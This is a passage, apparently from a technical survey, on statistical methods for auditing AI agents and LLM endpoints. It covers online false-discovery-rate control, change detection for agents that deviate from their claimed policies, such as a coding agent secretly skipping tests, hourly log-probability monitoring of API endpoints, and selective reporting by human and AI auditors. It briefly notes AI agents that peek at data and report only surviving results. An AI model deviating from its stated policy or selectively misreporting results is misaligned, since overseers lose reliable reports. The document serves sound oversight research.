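Like e-BH, both e-LOND and e-LORD make no use of the amount by which an e-value exceeds the threshold. *SCORE* (Kuang, Gang and Xia, 2026) returns this surplus to the budget, up to the amount the test used. An e-value one unit above the threshold is enough to restore the full amount, so most accusations use none of the budget overall. In 417,026 tests of how chemicals affect yeast strains, with a 10% limit on the false discovery rate, returning the surplus raised the number of discoveries from 25,954 with e-LORD to 28,808.

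A less strict version produced 44,210 discoveries in the yeast data. It divides the error budget used by all past tests by the current number of accusations, so each new accusation also reduces the amount counted against earlier tests. This requires a form of positive dependence between an honest agent's evidence and the eventual number of accusations. Nobody knows which of these discoveries are true, so the larger count does not show that the extra ones are correct.

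Xu, Fischer and Ramdas (2026), in *Improving online FDR procedures via online analogs of e-closure and compound e-values*, instead let the auditor transfer unused evidence from earlier agents to the current one. In their own analysis of the taxi data, this method made 16 detections inside the known disruptions, compared with 8 for e-LOND and 10 for an online form of closed e-BH. The computing time for online closed e-BH grew to about an hour for 3,000 tests.

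Transferred evidence is hard to defend when an accusation leads to a penalty. Once enough has accumulated, the formula allows the auditor to accuse an agent whose own e-value is zero. The FDR over the whole list stays within its limit, but the auditor could not show the agent's operator any evidence specific to that agent.

### When deviations are rare

An auditor who goes a long time without accusing an agent can lose nearly all statistical power, a problem known as alpha-death. For example, a test might detect a deviating agent 80% of the time at level 0.01. Under LOND with the slower series and no accusations so far, the same test detects the deviation 7% of the time if the agent is the 1,000th to arrive, 3% if it is the 10,000th and 1% if it is the 100,000th.

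A procedure that guarantees FDR control indefinitely cannot keep its test levels above a fixed minimum. When every agent is honest, the FDR equals the chance of ever accusing anyone, so that chance must stay within α. With such a minimum, an endless stream of tests would eventually produce a false accusation.

Rebjock and colleagues, who had in mind faults that occur in less than 1% of observations, therefore have the auditor control a decaying-memory FDR, in which an accusation counts a little less after every test. If the weight falls by 1% each time, an accusation 100 tests old counts for 37% of a new one, and one 500 tests old counts for less than 1%. Earlier work had proposed this measure but suggested that auditors stop testing whenever the levels became too low. Rebjock and colleagues object that a serious fault could go unnoticed during the pause, and that nothing guarantees the error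 rate after testing restarts.

Their version of LORD instead has a minimum level of αη(1 − δ), where δ is the factor by which the weights shrink and η is a constant that the auditor adds to the weighted number of accusations when calculating the false share. With α = 0.05, δ = 0.99 and η = 1, the level never falls below 0.0005, and the test in the example keeps about 45% power however long the quiet spell lasts.

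The drawback is that a large share of all the accusations ever made can be false. Suppose ten of 10,000 agents deviate. At the minimum level, the auditor would accuse four or five of them and about five honest agents, so around half of the accusations would be false. The decaying-memory rate would still be within 5%, because the weighted list is nearly empty most of the time and the false share then counts as almost zero. Rebjock and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated streams of 20,000 observations. As faults became rarer, the power of the standard procedures fell to zero, while the decaying versions kept detecting faults but a larger share of their accusations were false.

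Under ordinary alpha-investing, a run of correct accusations can build up such a large budget that the auditor later makes several false ones without breaching the overall limit. Decaying memory also reduces this risk, because old successes soon stop counting.

The share of recent accusations that are false may be the relevant measure for an operations team that checks each accusation and moves on, but it is a poor guide if every accused agent stays suspended. Zhang and colleagues also give decaying-memory versions of e-LORD and e-SAFFRON.

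### Reopening earlier cases

Early agents in a stream face strict significance levels because there are no accusations yet. Some would qualify for accusation if the auditor could return to them later. *An online generalization of the (e-)Benjamini-Hochberg procedure* (Fischer, Xu and Ramdas, 2025) lets an auditor turn an earlier acquittal into an accusation, but never the reverse.

After each arrival, the auditor using online e-BH finds the largest k such that at least k agents so far have e-values of at least 1/(kαγ_i), where i is the agent's place in the stream. The auditor then accuses all the agents that meet this threshold. Suppose α = 0.05, γ_i = 6/(π²i²), and the first two agents have e-values of 20 and 70. With no earlier accusations, e-LOND requires e-values of at least 32.9 for the first agent and 131.6 for the second, so it accuses neither. Online e-BH accuses both when the second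 arrives, because the thresholds for k = 2 are only 16.4 and 65.8.

Online e-BH accuses every agent that e-LOND accuses and sometimes more, and it also controls the FDR under any dependence. If the auditor knows there will be at most m agents and sets every γ_i to 1/m, online e-BH becomes ordinary e-BH once all m have arrived. Online BH works the same way with p-values, accusing agents whose p-values are at most kαγ_i, but it requires independence or positive dependence.

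Online BH, which can reopen cases, does not always catch more deviating agents than LORD. In Fischer and colleagues' simulations with 1,000 independent tests, LORD did better when the γ series fell quickly and online BH did better when it fell slowly. When each used the series that suited it better, they performed almost identically. Fischer and colleagues explain that both procedures can use the same total significance level, but an accusation raises the level only for later agents under LORD, and for earlier agents as well under online BH. The advantage of online BH is that it tolerates positive dependence.

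### Stopping at a time chosen from the results

Most online guarantees cover the FDR at any time fixed in advance. If the auditor decides beforehand to publish the list after the 1,000th agent, the expected share of false accusations on it is at most α. The actual share rises with each false accusation and falls with each correct one, so an auditor who watches the list before choosing when to publish can do so when the share is high. A guarantee for fixed times doesn't cover even a harmless rule, such as publishing after the hundredth accusation.

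A stronger guarantee limits the expected value of the highest false share that the list ever reaches, so it holds under any stopping rule. The proof for e-LOND already establishes this. An accused honest agent adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share at every later moment, so the bound also applies at the moment when the share is highest. The same reasoning covers LOND with independent p-values, and e-LORD under its own condition.

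Online BH does not have this property, even when the p-values are independent. Fischer and colleagues consider a stream that begins with many honest agents and continues with blatant offenders. Each offender loosens the thresholds for everyone before it, so honest agents can be accused long after they arrived, and the accuser can stop when a high share of the accusations are false. The FDR can then approach α(1 + ln(1/α)), which is about 20% at a nominal level α of 5%. It cannot exceed this bound if the honest agents' p-values are independent or positively dependent.

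| Procedure | Condition for a 5% limit at fixed times | Limit at a time chosen from the results |
|---|---|---|
| LOND | Independence or positive dependence | 5% if independent, 20% if positively dependent |
| LORD, SAFFRON, ADDIS | Independence, with some extensions | None proved under these conditions |
| e-LOND | None | 5% |
| e-LORD | e-values valid given earlier results | 5% |
| Online BH | Independence or positive dependence | 20% |
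| Online e-BH | None | 5% |

An auditor who wants to keep looking at the list can report a bound on its errors instead of controlling their average. Fischer and Ramdas (2025), in *Admissible online closed testing must employ e-values*, construct lower bounds on the number of correct accusations in any part of the list. With 95% confidence, all of these bounds hold at once and at every time, even if the auditor stops after the 50th accusation or chooses which names to pursue after seeing the evidence.

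### Suspending now or accusing later

If a marketplace must decide whether to suspend each agent as it arrives, e-LOND is the safest of these procedures, because agents from different developers may share a model or a grader without the auditor knowing. E-LORD is worth considering if each agent's evidence is valid regardless of earlier results, especially when the auditor knows roughly how many agents will come. The fraction of the remaining budget spent on each test should be on the order of one divided by that number. An auditor who spends 0.1% of the remaining budget per test has 37% of the original budget left after 1,000 agents, but less than 0.005% after 10,000.

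Online e-BH would suspend at least as many agents on arrival as e-LOND, but it would also suspend some that had already passed, because other agents had misbehaved since. That is difficult to justify for a penalty, but much less so for a list of agents to investigate. Online e-BH therefore suits accusations that can wait, such as referrals to a review team that meets every month. If each case has to close by a certain date, Fischer and colleagues' e-TOAD procedure lets the auditor reopen it until then. e-TOAD is the same as e-LOND when deadlines are immediate and the same as online e-BH when there are none.

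Investigators who review accused agents learn which accusations were right. The online procedures described here do not use that information. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (2025) studies how to use it to gain power while still limiting errors.

When a single wrongful suspension would do serious harm, the auditor should limit the FWER with alpha-spending. Under the slower series, the auditor then tests the 1,000th agent at a significance level of 0.0000019, no matter how many agents have already been caught.

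## Detecting which agents have changed during deployment

Many agents follow their claimed policy for months, then deviate because someone updates the model, edits its instructions or breaks into the system. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne et al., 2026) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on the platform X with a modified system prompt. It also cites faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that at their peak degraded 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 and went unnoticed for weeks. An auditor who tests such an agent over its whole record mixes data from before the deviation with data from after it.

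### Restarting the count

Evidence accumulated from the start is slow to reveal a change because the agent's earlier honest behaviour counts in its favour. Suppose again that a coding agent claims to skip the tests on 2% of its submissions and the auditor bets on 4%. After 10,000 honest submissions, the natural logarithm of the evidence is typically about −63. If the agent then starts skipping the tests on 4% of submissions, the logarithm takes about 8,000 more submissions to return to zero.

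The auditor would like to start counting when the agent changes, but doesn't know when that will be. Two classic statistics get around this by starting a new count at every observation. If L_t is the likelihood ratio for observation t, and both statistics begin at zero, then

CUSUM: M_t = max(M_(t−1), 1) × L_t

Shiryaev–Roberts: M_t = (M_(t−1) + 1) × L_t

With CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, the auditor restarts the bet from one unit whenever the evidence is below 1. With Shiryaev–Roberts, the auditor starts a new one-unit bet at every observation and adds up the current values of all the bets. Suppose the agent runs the tests on two submissions and skips them on the third, giving ratios of 0.98, 0.98 and 2. The ordinary product is 1.92 and CUSUM is 2. Shiryaev–Roberts is 1.92 + 1.96 + 2 = 5.88, with one term for each starting point. Both statistics include a bet that starts when the agent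 changes, so losses from before the change don't reduce that bet's value.

### Average run length

The Shiryaev–Roberts total grows even when the agent is honest. After t observations the auditor has staked t units, and bets against an honest agent break even on average, so the expected total is t. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises this property. An e-detector is a running measure of evidence whose expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time when nothing has changed. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it is an e-detector too. The observations need not be independent, and any nonnegative factor that averages at most 1 given the past can replace the likelihood ratio. This matters for language models because classic methods often need a known or simple distribution before the change, which *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured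 Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) considers impractical for generated text.

The usual measure of false alarms is the average run length, the expected time to a false alarm when nothing changes. If the auditor raises an alarm when an e-detector reaches b, the average run length is at least b, because the evidence at the alarm is at least b and its expected value is at most the expected waiting time. With b = 10,000, the auditor of one honest coding agent waits at least 10,000 submissions on average for a false alarm. If the agent starts skipping 4% of tests, an alarm typically follows within about 1,160 submissions, however long the agent was honest before. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts statistics at an average run length of 1,000. CUSUM had the shorter delay in the worst case, which is a change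 right at the start, and Shiryaev–Roberts was faster when the change came later.

A monitor can have a long average run length and still often raise false alarms early. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm immediately half the time and otherwise waits 20,000 observations has an average run length of about 10,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors rule this out, because their probability of a false alarm by time t is at most t/b, where b is the alarm threshold. With b = 10,000, the probability of a false alarm in the first 100 observations is at most 1%.

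In a fleet, false alarms add up across agents. If 10,000 honest agents each have an average run length of 10,000 submissions, and the auditor restarts an agent's count after each alarm, there will be about one false alarm each time every agent makes one more submission.

### The first alarm in an unchanged fleet

Correcting for the number of agents makes false alarms rarer, but Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that it cannot control the FDR at every stopping time if the average run length is finite. A finite average run length means that a false alarm will eventually occur. If no agent ever changes and the auditor reports at the first alarm, every reported agent is a false discovery, so the FDR is 1. Raising the average run length from 10,000 observations to ten million delays the report, but the FDR is still 1.

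The stopped e-BH procedure avoids this conflict because it uses e-processes. At a 5% limit, at least 95% of unchanged fleets never produce an accusation, so the average run length is infinite. The auditor can adapt an e-process to late changes by dividing the initial unit among all possible starting times, with a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) for time j. These shares add up to 1. If the coding agent changes after 10,000 submissions, the bet that starts then has a stake of about one hundred-millionth of a unit, and the auditor needs about 2,300 extra submissions to make up for this small stake.

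### Error over patience

Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose letting the permitted error grow with the time spent monitoring. Their measure, error over patience, is the FDR at a stopping time divided by the expected stopping time. They take the largest value of this ratio over all stopping rules with a finite expected duration and all possible times at which agents might change. If this value is at most α, an auditor who monitors for an expected B observations has an FDR of at most αB. To keep the FDR at or below q, the auditor sets α = q/B. The auditor can still report at the first alarm, at the fifth or when the money runs out, provided that the expected duration is at most B, which a deadline of B observations guarantees.

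The e-d-BH procedure applies the e-BH rule to e-detectors, so accusing r of K agents together requires evidence of at least K/(αr) against each. The proof follows that of e-BH, except that the expected evidence against an honest agent can exceed 1. It is at most the expected time the auditor has watched the agent while it was honest, so the FDR is at most α times the expected duration of monitoring. The bound is lower if some agents change early, because an agent stops adding to it once it changes.

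The table compares ways of detecting the coding agent that changes after 10,000 submissions. The agent is one of the 10,000 in the fleet. The auditor accuses 100 agents together with a 5% limit, and e-d-BH has an expected duration of 20,000 submissions per agent.

| Evidence | Submissions needed after the change |
|---|---|
| Product from the start of the record | 9,000 |
| e-process divided among starting times | 3,300 |
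| Shiryaev–Roberts with e-d-BH | 2,200 |
| Product started exactly at the change | 960 |

The two middle figures count only the bet that starts when the agent changes. Bets started shortly before or after also grow, so actual detection is faster. E-d-BH beats the e-process here because its extra requirement depends on the planned duration, not on how late the change comes. But its guarantee weakens the longer monitoring lasts. If the auditor continued monitoring for an expected 400,000 submissions, the bound on the FDR would reach 100%.

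Agents may depend on each other, but the evidence against each one must remain valid when the stopping rule uses the whole fleet's records, as with stopped e-BH. The theorem also assumes that each agent changes at most once. Its guarantee covers only the current list, so it does not apply if an auditor keeps accusing an agent after the evidence against it falls and it leaves the list.

### What the simulations found

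Dandapanthula and Ramdas simulated 100 independent streams of normally distributed measurements with a standard deviation of 1. In some runs, 10 or 50 of the streams shifted upwards by 0.5 after 100 observations. Monitoring lasted at most 400 observations with an error budget of 5%, so e-d-BH needed evidence of 800,000 to flag one stream alone, or 80,000 from each stream to flag ten together. The comparison included e-d-Bonferroni, which requires 800,000 from every stream it flags, and separate Shiryaev–Roberts charts, which allow for the length of monitoring but not for the number of streams.

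| Procedure | Chance of any false alarm if nothing changes | Observations to identify 80% of 10 changes | Observations to identify 80% of 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| e-d-Bonferroni | 3.1% | 104 | 112 |
| e-d-BH | 3.1% | 85 | 77 |

Like Benjamini–Hochberg, e-d-BH gains most when many streams change. This advantage persisted with heavy-tailed measurements and with counts that depended on the previous count.

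A method that only detects whether anything has changed can be much faster. In another simulation with 50 streams, all methods had an average run length of about 1,000. When half the streams shifted by 0.4, e-d-BH took 27 observations to raise its first alarm, while a method that sums the logarithms of all the CUSUM statistics took eight. When only five streams shifted, e-d-BH took 44 and the summing method took 37. An auditor who is mainly concerned about a faulty update to the whole fleet could run the summing method alongside e-d-BH, and use e-d-BH to identify which agents have changed.

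### Reporting on fixed dates

Some auditors publish on dates set in advance, such as the first of every month, and don't need a guarantee for the first alarm. *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks* (Lee, Chen and Li, 2025) introduces SHEREF for this case. SHEREF divides each agent's Shiryaev–Roberts statistic by the elapsed time t and applies e-BH to the results. An honest agent's statistic averages at most t, so dividing by t gives an e-value, and e-BH keeps the FDR within its limit at every fixed time.

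SHEREF also allows agents to join or leave the fleet, as long as the choice doesn't depend on their future behaviour and the number active at once has a known maximum. It requires knowing the distributions of the measurements before and after a change. Lee and colleagues tested it on 100 sensors over 30 time steps, replacing each sensor as soon as the procedure flagged it. With a 10% limit on FDR and measurements that shared a source of noise, SHEREF made about 795 detections per run, compared with 415 and 648 for two earlier methods, and its FDR peaked at 1.3%. A version that assumes positive dependence made 901 detections, and its FDR peaked at 8.1%.

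If the auditor suspends flagged agents, the FDR limit applies to each day's batch of accusations, not to the growing list of suspended agents. It also doesn't cover a report made at the first alarm, when the FDR can be high. Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested an older procedure that applies Benjamini–Hochberg to CUSUM p-values at each time. When nothing had changed, its FDR was about 5% at fixed times but 91% at the first alarm. In their simulation, SHEREF's FDR at the first alarm was 5.9%. It identified 80% of 50 changes with a delay of 68 observations, nine fewer than e-d-BH, because its threshold starts lower and rises to e-d-BH's only at the end of the planned period. If monitoring continues after that, the threshold keeps rising and late changes become harder to detect.

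### Assuming how often agents change

Bayesian methods reduce the delay by starting from a prior distribution for when each agent will change. At every step, the auditor uses this prior and the data to calculate the probability that each agent is still honest. In one method, the auditor then accuses the largest group of agents whose average probability of being honest is at most 5%.

The resulting FDR limit holds on average over the prior, so it depends on the prior being right. Dandapanthula and Ramdas used a prior in which half the streams never change and the rest change after 100 observations on average. When the simulated changes followed this prior, the Bayesian method made its first report 26 observations after the first change, compared with 53 for e-d-BH, and its FDR was 3.8%. When nothing changed, its FDR at the first report was 95%, because the prior made changes seem likely and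 so weak evidence was enough to trigger a report. A second Bayesian method, which in effect reports a stream only when it is very likely to have changed, had an FDR of 2.9% in the same unchanged fleet.

An auditor with years of records on similar agents might be able to choose a reasonable prior, but there is little to base one on for a new kind of agent or attack.

### Hourly monitoring of 189 endpoints

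The 2024 audit of 31 endpoints tested each one at a single point in time. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. Each request contained only the letter "x" and asked for one token of output and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. The log probabilities fluctuate even when the model stays the same, partly because other users' requests affect the calculation. In laboratory tests on five models, the method could often detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, it would cost about $0.14 per endpoint per year.

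Every hour, Chauvin and colleagues compared the average log probabilities in two adjacent windows of 24 readings. They reported a change if the average difference exceeded 1.0 (a shift in token probabilities by a factor of about 2.7) and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent mean. With this rule, they found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints from seven providers. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2 per endpoint per year, while 19 OpenAI endpoints had none.

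They set the thresholds by judgment because they had no record of when the models had really changed. An ordinary significance level would not have worked. Testing all 189 endpoints every hour for 120 days would mean about 544,000 tests, and at level 0.001 about 544 false alarms if nothing changed. The actual monitoring covered 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hourly tests, which would still give about 375 false alarms. These would come in clusters, because neighbouring tests share most of their readings, but there would still be far too many to investigate.

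A threshold of twelve standard deviations would prevent false alarms if the distribution were normal, but for a distribution of unknown shape, the probability of a result that extreme can be as high as 1 in 145. That would allow about 2,600 false alarms in 375,000 tests. The rule also requires a difference above 1.0, which makes so many false alarms unlikely, but nobody has measured the rule's error rate. An auditor could estimate it by running the rule for several months on models that the auditor hosts and knows to be unchanged.

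Looser rules can raise many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026) tested methods for detecting changes in language models that grade other systems' output. On two datasets in which nothing had changed, a rolling comparison with the recent average, which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of streams. An e-process using the same data raised them on 3%.

The providers' replies did not settle which of the 37 changes were real. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer. The method also can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. In one case the probabilities stayed the same and only the decoded tokens changed, which probably reflects a superficial change to the tokenizer. A flag is therefore evidence only that an endpoint's output changed, but such changes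 still matter to researchers who need reproducible results.

### An error budget for the same endpoints

Error over patience gives a way to set the threshold in advance. Suppose the auditor accepts an FDR of 10% and expects to monitor for 120 days, or 2,880 hours. The level is then

α = 0.1 / 2,880 ≈ 0.000035

With 189 endpoints, e-d-BH requires an evidence value of about 5.4 million to flag a single endpoint as changed, or about 188,000 for each of 29 endpoints flagged together. If no endpoint ever changes, the average time to the first flag is at least 28,800 hours, or more than three years.

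The auditor also needs an e-detector for log probabilities, whose distribution is unknown. Dandapanthula and Ramdas suggest a factor that uses only the sign of each measurement. Suppose that, while an endpoint is unchanged, each hourly reading is equally likely to be above or below a known median, regardless of earlier readings. The auditor can then multiply the evidence by 1.5 for a reading above the median and by 0.5 for one below. If a change pushes every later reading above the median, the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic reaches 5.4 million within 36 hours. The average of two detectors, one for each direction, reaches that level within 38 hours.

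The number of tests therefore matters much less than it first appears. With one reading a day, the planned duration would be 120 observations instead of 2,880 and the threshold would be 1/24 as high, but reaching that threshold would take 28 days.

The assumption about the median may be hard to satisfy. If heavy afternoon traffic shifts the readings, several in a row will fall on the same side of the median, and the evidence against an unchanged endpoint will grow too quickly. The auditor could compare each reading with the median for that hour of the day. After a real change, the old medians no longer apply. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that the auditor may then have to suspend the old calibration and build a new one.

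### The 2026 follow-up

Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, return log probabilities. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues therefore developed a method that needs only the output. It uses prompts for which two or more tokens are almost tied as the model's top choice. At a temperature of zero, an unchanged model keeps switching between these tokens, but even a small change to its weights usually makes it return the same one every time. They searched 131 endpoints, covering 78 models and 34 providers, and found such prompts for up to 78% of the endpoints.

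The monitoring covered 53 endpoints from an earlier set, not all 131, with up to five prompts per endpoint and three samples of each prompt per day, for 23 days. With only three samples, an unchanged model choosing between two exactly tied tokens returns the same one every time with probability 25%. A rule that raised an alarm whenever a known token failed to appear would therefore give a false alarm on a quarter of days for each such prompt.

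Chauvin and colleagues instead averaged the difference from the reference samples over the prompts. They reported a change only if this average stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for an equally long period. With five exactly tied prompts, the average reaches 0.5 only if every prompt gives the same token three times, which happens by chance on about one day in a thousand. If the days were independent, the chance of four such days in a row would be about one in a trillion. The true risk is higher because real ties are less exact and a provider might send requests to different hardware for a week. Even so, an auditor can check why requiring a change to persist protects honest endpoints, which is harder to do for a threshold of 12 standard deviations.

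The rule found changes at eight of the 53 endpoints. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one. Two others, both affecting a DeepSeek model, may be related to another entry in the same changelog. The Mistral replacement is the only one of the 45 suspected changes in the two studies that a provider's records directly confirm.

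## Selective reporting by accusers

Every guarantee described so far covers a family of tests, and it holds only if the family includes all the tests from which the accuser picked accusations. Readers usually see only the accusations. An accuser can therefore calculate valid p-values for every test and still publish a list that is mostly or entirely false. This can happen when the accuser stops testing once the evidence looks worst, or selects among agents or among analyses of one agent. It can also happen across accusers if only the successful ones publish.

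### Selecting agents, analyses and accusers

Suppose an accuser tests 1,000 honest agents at level 0.01 and publishes only the names and p-values of the ten or so that fail. A reader who assumes the accuser tested only those ten will find the evidence overwhelming, because ten honest agents would all fail with probability 10^-20. A reader who runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure on the published p-values, with a 5% limit on the false discovery rate, would still accuse all ten, because the threshold for ten accusations from ten tests is 0.05 and every published p-value is at most 0.01. With all 1,000 p-values, the threshold for ten accusations would be 0.0005, and the accuser would accuse nobody in 95% of such audits.

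An accuser can also try many analyses on one agent, comparing its tool choices, reply lengths and refusals over the last day, week or month. Twenty independent tests of an honest agent at level 0.05 yield at least one false positive with probability 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Half the time, the smallest of the 20 p-values is below 0.034. Tests on overlapping windows share data, which usually lowers the chance of a false positive, but a reader who doesn't know which windows the accuser used can't tell by how much.

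The damage is greater when an auditor searches a whole fleet in this way. In the fleet of 10,000 with 100 deviating agents, suppose that only one of the 20 tests is sensitive to the deviation. If the auditor keeps each agent's smallest p-value and runs the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure with a 5% limit, the list will contain roughly 1,200 agents, about 94% of them honest. Multiplying each agent's smallest p-value by 20 first, which is Bonferroni's method, restores the guarantee.

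Many accusers can mislead readers even if none of them does anything unusual. Suppose 40 research groups each test the same honest provider once, at level 0.05 and on their own data, and publish only if they find a deviation. There is an 87% chance that at least one group publishes and a 60% chance that at least two do, in which case readers see independent groups that agree.

Heller (2011), in *Discussion of "Multiple Testing for Exploratory Research"*, addresses this problem by putting a lower bound on the number of studies that reproduced a finding. A simple version tests whether at least two of the 40 groups found something real by multiplying the second-smallest p-value by 39. If at most one group had found something real, at least 39 would have tested a true null hypothesis, and the second-smallest p-value overall could not be smaller than the smallest of theirs. Two published p-values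 of 0.03 and 0.04 give 39 × 0.04, which is more than 1 and so provides no evidence that the finding reproduced. A reader who knew of only two groups would multiply 0.04 by one and think it had.

AI agents that run their own tests can select results in all these ways without intending to mislead. Lindon, who works on software experiments at Netflix, warned in 2026 that such agents peek at accumulating data, follow up borderline results and report only those that survive, because they optimise for finding an answer. A single trial release of new software can involve hundreds of metrics, which gives an agent many results to select from.

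A reader deciding whether to believe a published accusation needs the error rate of the whole process that led to publication, including any hidden tests. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) defends a view on which hidden tests do not inflate error rates, because error rates belong to the inferences that a researcher formally reports. On this view, a test of one agent at level 0.01 has a 1% error rate however many other agents the accuser tested. That is correct for an agent chosen beforehand, since testing 999 others does not change the chance of wrongly flagging that agent. But the accuser of the 1,000 honest agents chose whom to report by looking at the results, and every published accusation was false.

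### How often AI auditors are wrong

Madras and colleagues tested language models that search for patterns in another model's behaviour and decide for themselves what to report. Each pattern corresponds to a null hypothesis, such as "when asked to summarise a famous novel, the model exceeds 100 words at most 20% of the time". In the two text tasks, the auditing model had to find dishes for which the target model wrote longer recipes in French than in English, and subjects on which the target answered without hedging words. In the three image tasks, the auditing model looked for prompts that produced too many cats of one colour, prompts that produced too many right-handed people, and half-drawn patterns that the target could or could not complete as a mirror image.

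Madras and colleagues tried five existing auditing methods, none of which included a statistical test. Nobody has a complete list of a model's true behaviours, so they used replication to estimate the share of reported patterns that were false. For each pattern, they put 100 fresh queries to the target and calculated a new p-value, then applied Storey's estimator to the full set of p-values. A simpler count, which treated every pattern with a new p-value above 0.05 as false, mostly agreed with this estimate on average. The same auditing model took part in both the search and the replication, so the same misunderstanding could affect both.

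These methods had overall FDRs of about 0.4 to 0.95. The table shows their FDRs by type of task, before and after Madras and colleagues added e-BH with a 10% limit.

| Auditing method | Text | Images | Text with e-BH | Images with e-BH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the target about itself | 93% | 67% | 1% | 19% |
| Fixed queries, one sample each | 70% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| Fixed queries, several samples each | 63% | 59% | 2% | 10% |
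| Queries adapted to earlier answers | 45% | 51% | 0% | 10% |
| Adapted queries with a research log | 27% | 53% | 2% | 10% |

Choosing a better auditing model was not a reliable fix. On the recipe task, the method that adapted its queries had an FDR of 8% with a Claude model as auditor and 83% with a Gemini model. With a research log added, Claude had the higher rate, at 45% compared with 19% for Gemini.

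Some false reports were far from the truth. One claimed that a GPT image model often failed on dense patterns and dark backgrounds, but the model completed 99 of 100 fresh examples correctly. A true report about the same model concerned columns of stacked characters, where it completed only 70 of 100 examples correctly, against a benchmark of 90%.

To add e-BH, Madras and colleagues had each method use half its queries to search and the other half to test what it had found. The false discovery rate still stayed above the 10% target on some tasks, possibly because hypotheses were too badly specified to test properly.

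Adding e-BH reduced the number of true discoveries by 36% on average, partly because it requires the number of tests, or an upper limit on it, before the audit begins. Suppose an auditor tests honest agents one after another and instead sets each threshold using the number tested so far. After the kth test, a lone accusation at a 5% limit requires an e-value of 20k. An honest agent can have an e-value of 20k with probability 1/(20k) and zero otherwise, because an e-value only has to average at most 1 for honest agents. If the auditor stops at the first accusation or after 100 agents, the chance of a false accusation is 23% rather than 5%. Auditors usually avoid this by fixing the largest number of tests that the query budget allows. With 400 queries in batches of 50, that number is eight, so an auditor who ends up testing only four patterns must use thresholds twice as high as four tests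 would require.

DISCO, the method that Madras and colleagues propose, uses the actual number of tests. In each round, the auditing program picks a new or earlier pattern, runs a batch of queries and multiplies the evidence for that pattern by the result. When the queries run out, it applies e-BH to all the patterns it has tested. To prevent the evidence from influencing the number of tests too much, the method relies on four assumptions:

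1. The program stops testing a pattern once its evidence reaches a ceiling or it has had a set number of rounds. The main experiments used a ceiling of 50 and three rounds.
2. When choosing what to test next, the program sees only a broad category for each pattern's evidence and none of the target's outputs.
3. The distribution of p-values under a true null hypothesis is known.
4. Given the query, the target's output doesn't depend on earlier queries or outputs.

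The resulting bound is

FDR ≤ αA + KP

where K is the largest number of patterns that the budget allows, P is the probability that a true null hypothesis ever reaches the ceiling, and A is the largest average evidence for one that has stayed below it. For a nominal level of 5%, typical settings give bounds between 4.6% and 11%, and the auditor can lower the nominal level to compensate. The experiments used a tighter bound, calculated after each run, that allows for a small probability of failure, about 3% on average. The fourth assumption suits a fixed model better than an agent with a memory, or a service that changes during the audit.

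DISCO confirmed an average of 7.1 discoveries per run on the text tasks and 6.9 on the image tasks. A similar search with a fixed maximum number of tests confirmed 4.4 and 4.1, and the best of the five older methods with e-BH confirmed 3.0 and 2.7. DISCO's estimated FDR was about 1% or less. Its advantage disappeared on the mirror-image task, where both DISCO and the search with a fixed maximum confirmed about one pattern per run.

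A cruder rule did nearly as well as DISCO in these experiments. It reports any pattern whose own evidence passes 10, without correcting for the number of tests. It made 7.9 and 5.9 confirmed discoveries, with an estimated FDR of about 1%. But in a simulated search where real patterns were rare, as they are in a mostly honest fleet, the cruder rule exceeded its FDR limit and DISCO did not.

### Naming only part of a list

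An accuser who controls the FDR over a full list can still mislead readers by publishing only part of it. Suppose an audit with a 5% limit accuses 100 agents, 95 of them correctly. All 95 belong to one company that quietly replaced its model, and the five false accusations are against its competitors' agents. If the accuser publishes only those five, every published accusation is false, although the audit was sound.

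Selective reporting can be innocent. Goeman, de Heide and Solari (2025) note in *The e-Partitioning Principle of False Discovery Rate Control* that genetics researchers commonly run an FDR procedure and then discard the findings with small estimated effects. An auditor who drops minor deviations from a list does the same, and the original guarantee does not cover the remaining findings. Even keeping only the smallest p-values can break the guarantee if the accuser decides how many to keep after seeing them.

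Goeman and colleagues show how to work out which shorter lists an accuser can safely publish. Their method produces a collection of lists, and the highest share of false accusations in any of them is at most α on average. The accuser can then publish any list in the collection for any reason. For e-values, a list belongs to the collection if it passes the test used in closed e-BH.

In the earlier example, three agents have e-values of 60, 39 and 11, and the limit is 5%. The accuser can publish any part of this list except the third agent alone. If that agent is honest, a list with only its name is entirely false, and publishing it would require an e-value of at least 20. Its name makes only half of a two-name list false, which requires an e-value of 10, so 11 is enough. A regulator who splits a long list into one list per company has to make the same check for each company.

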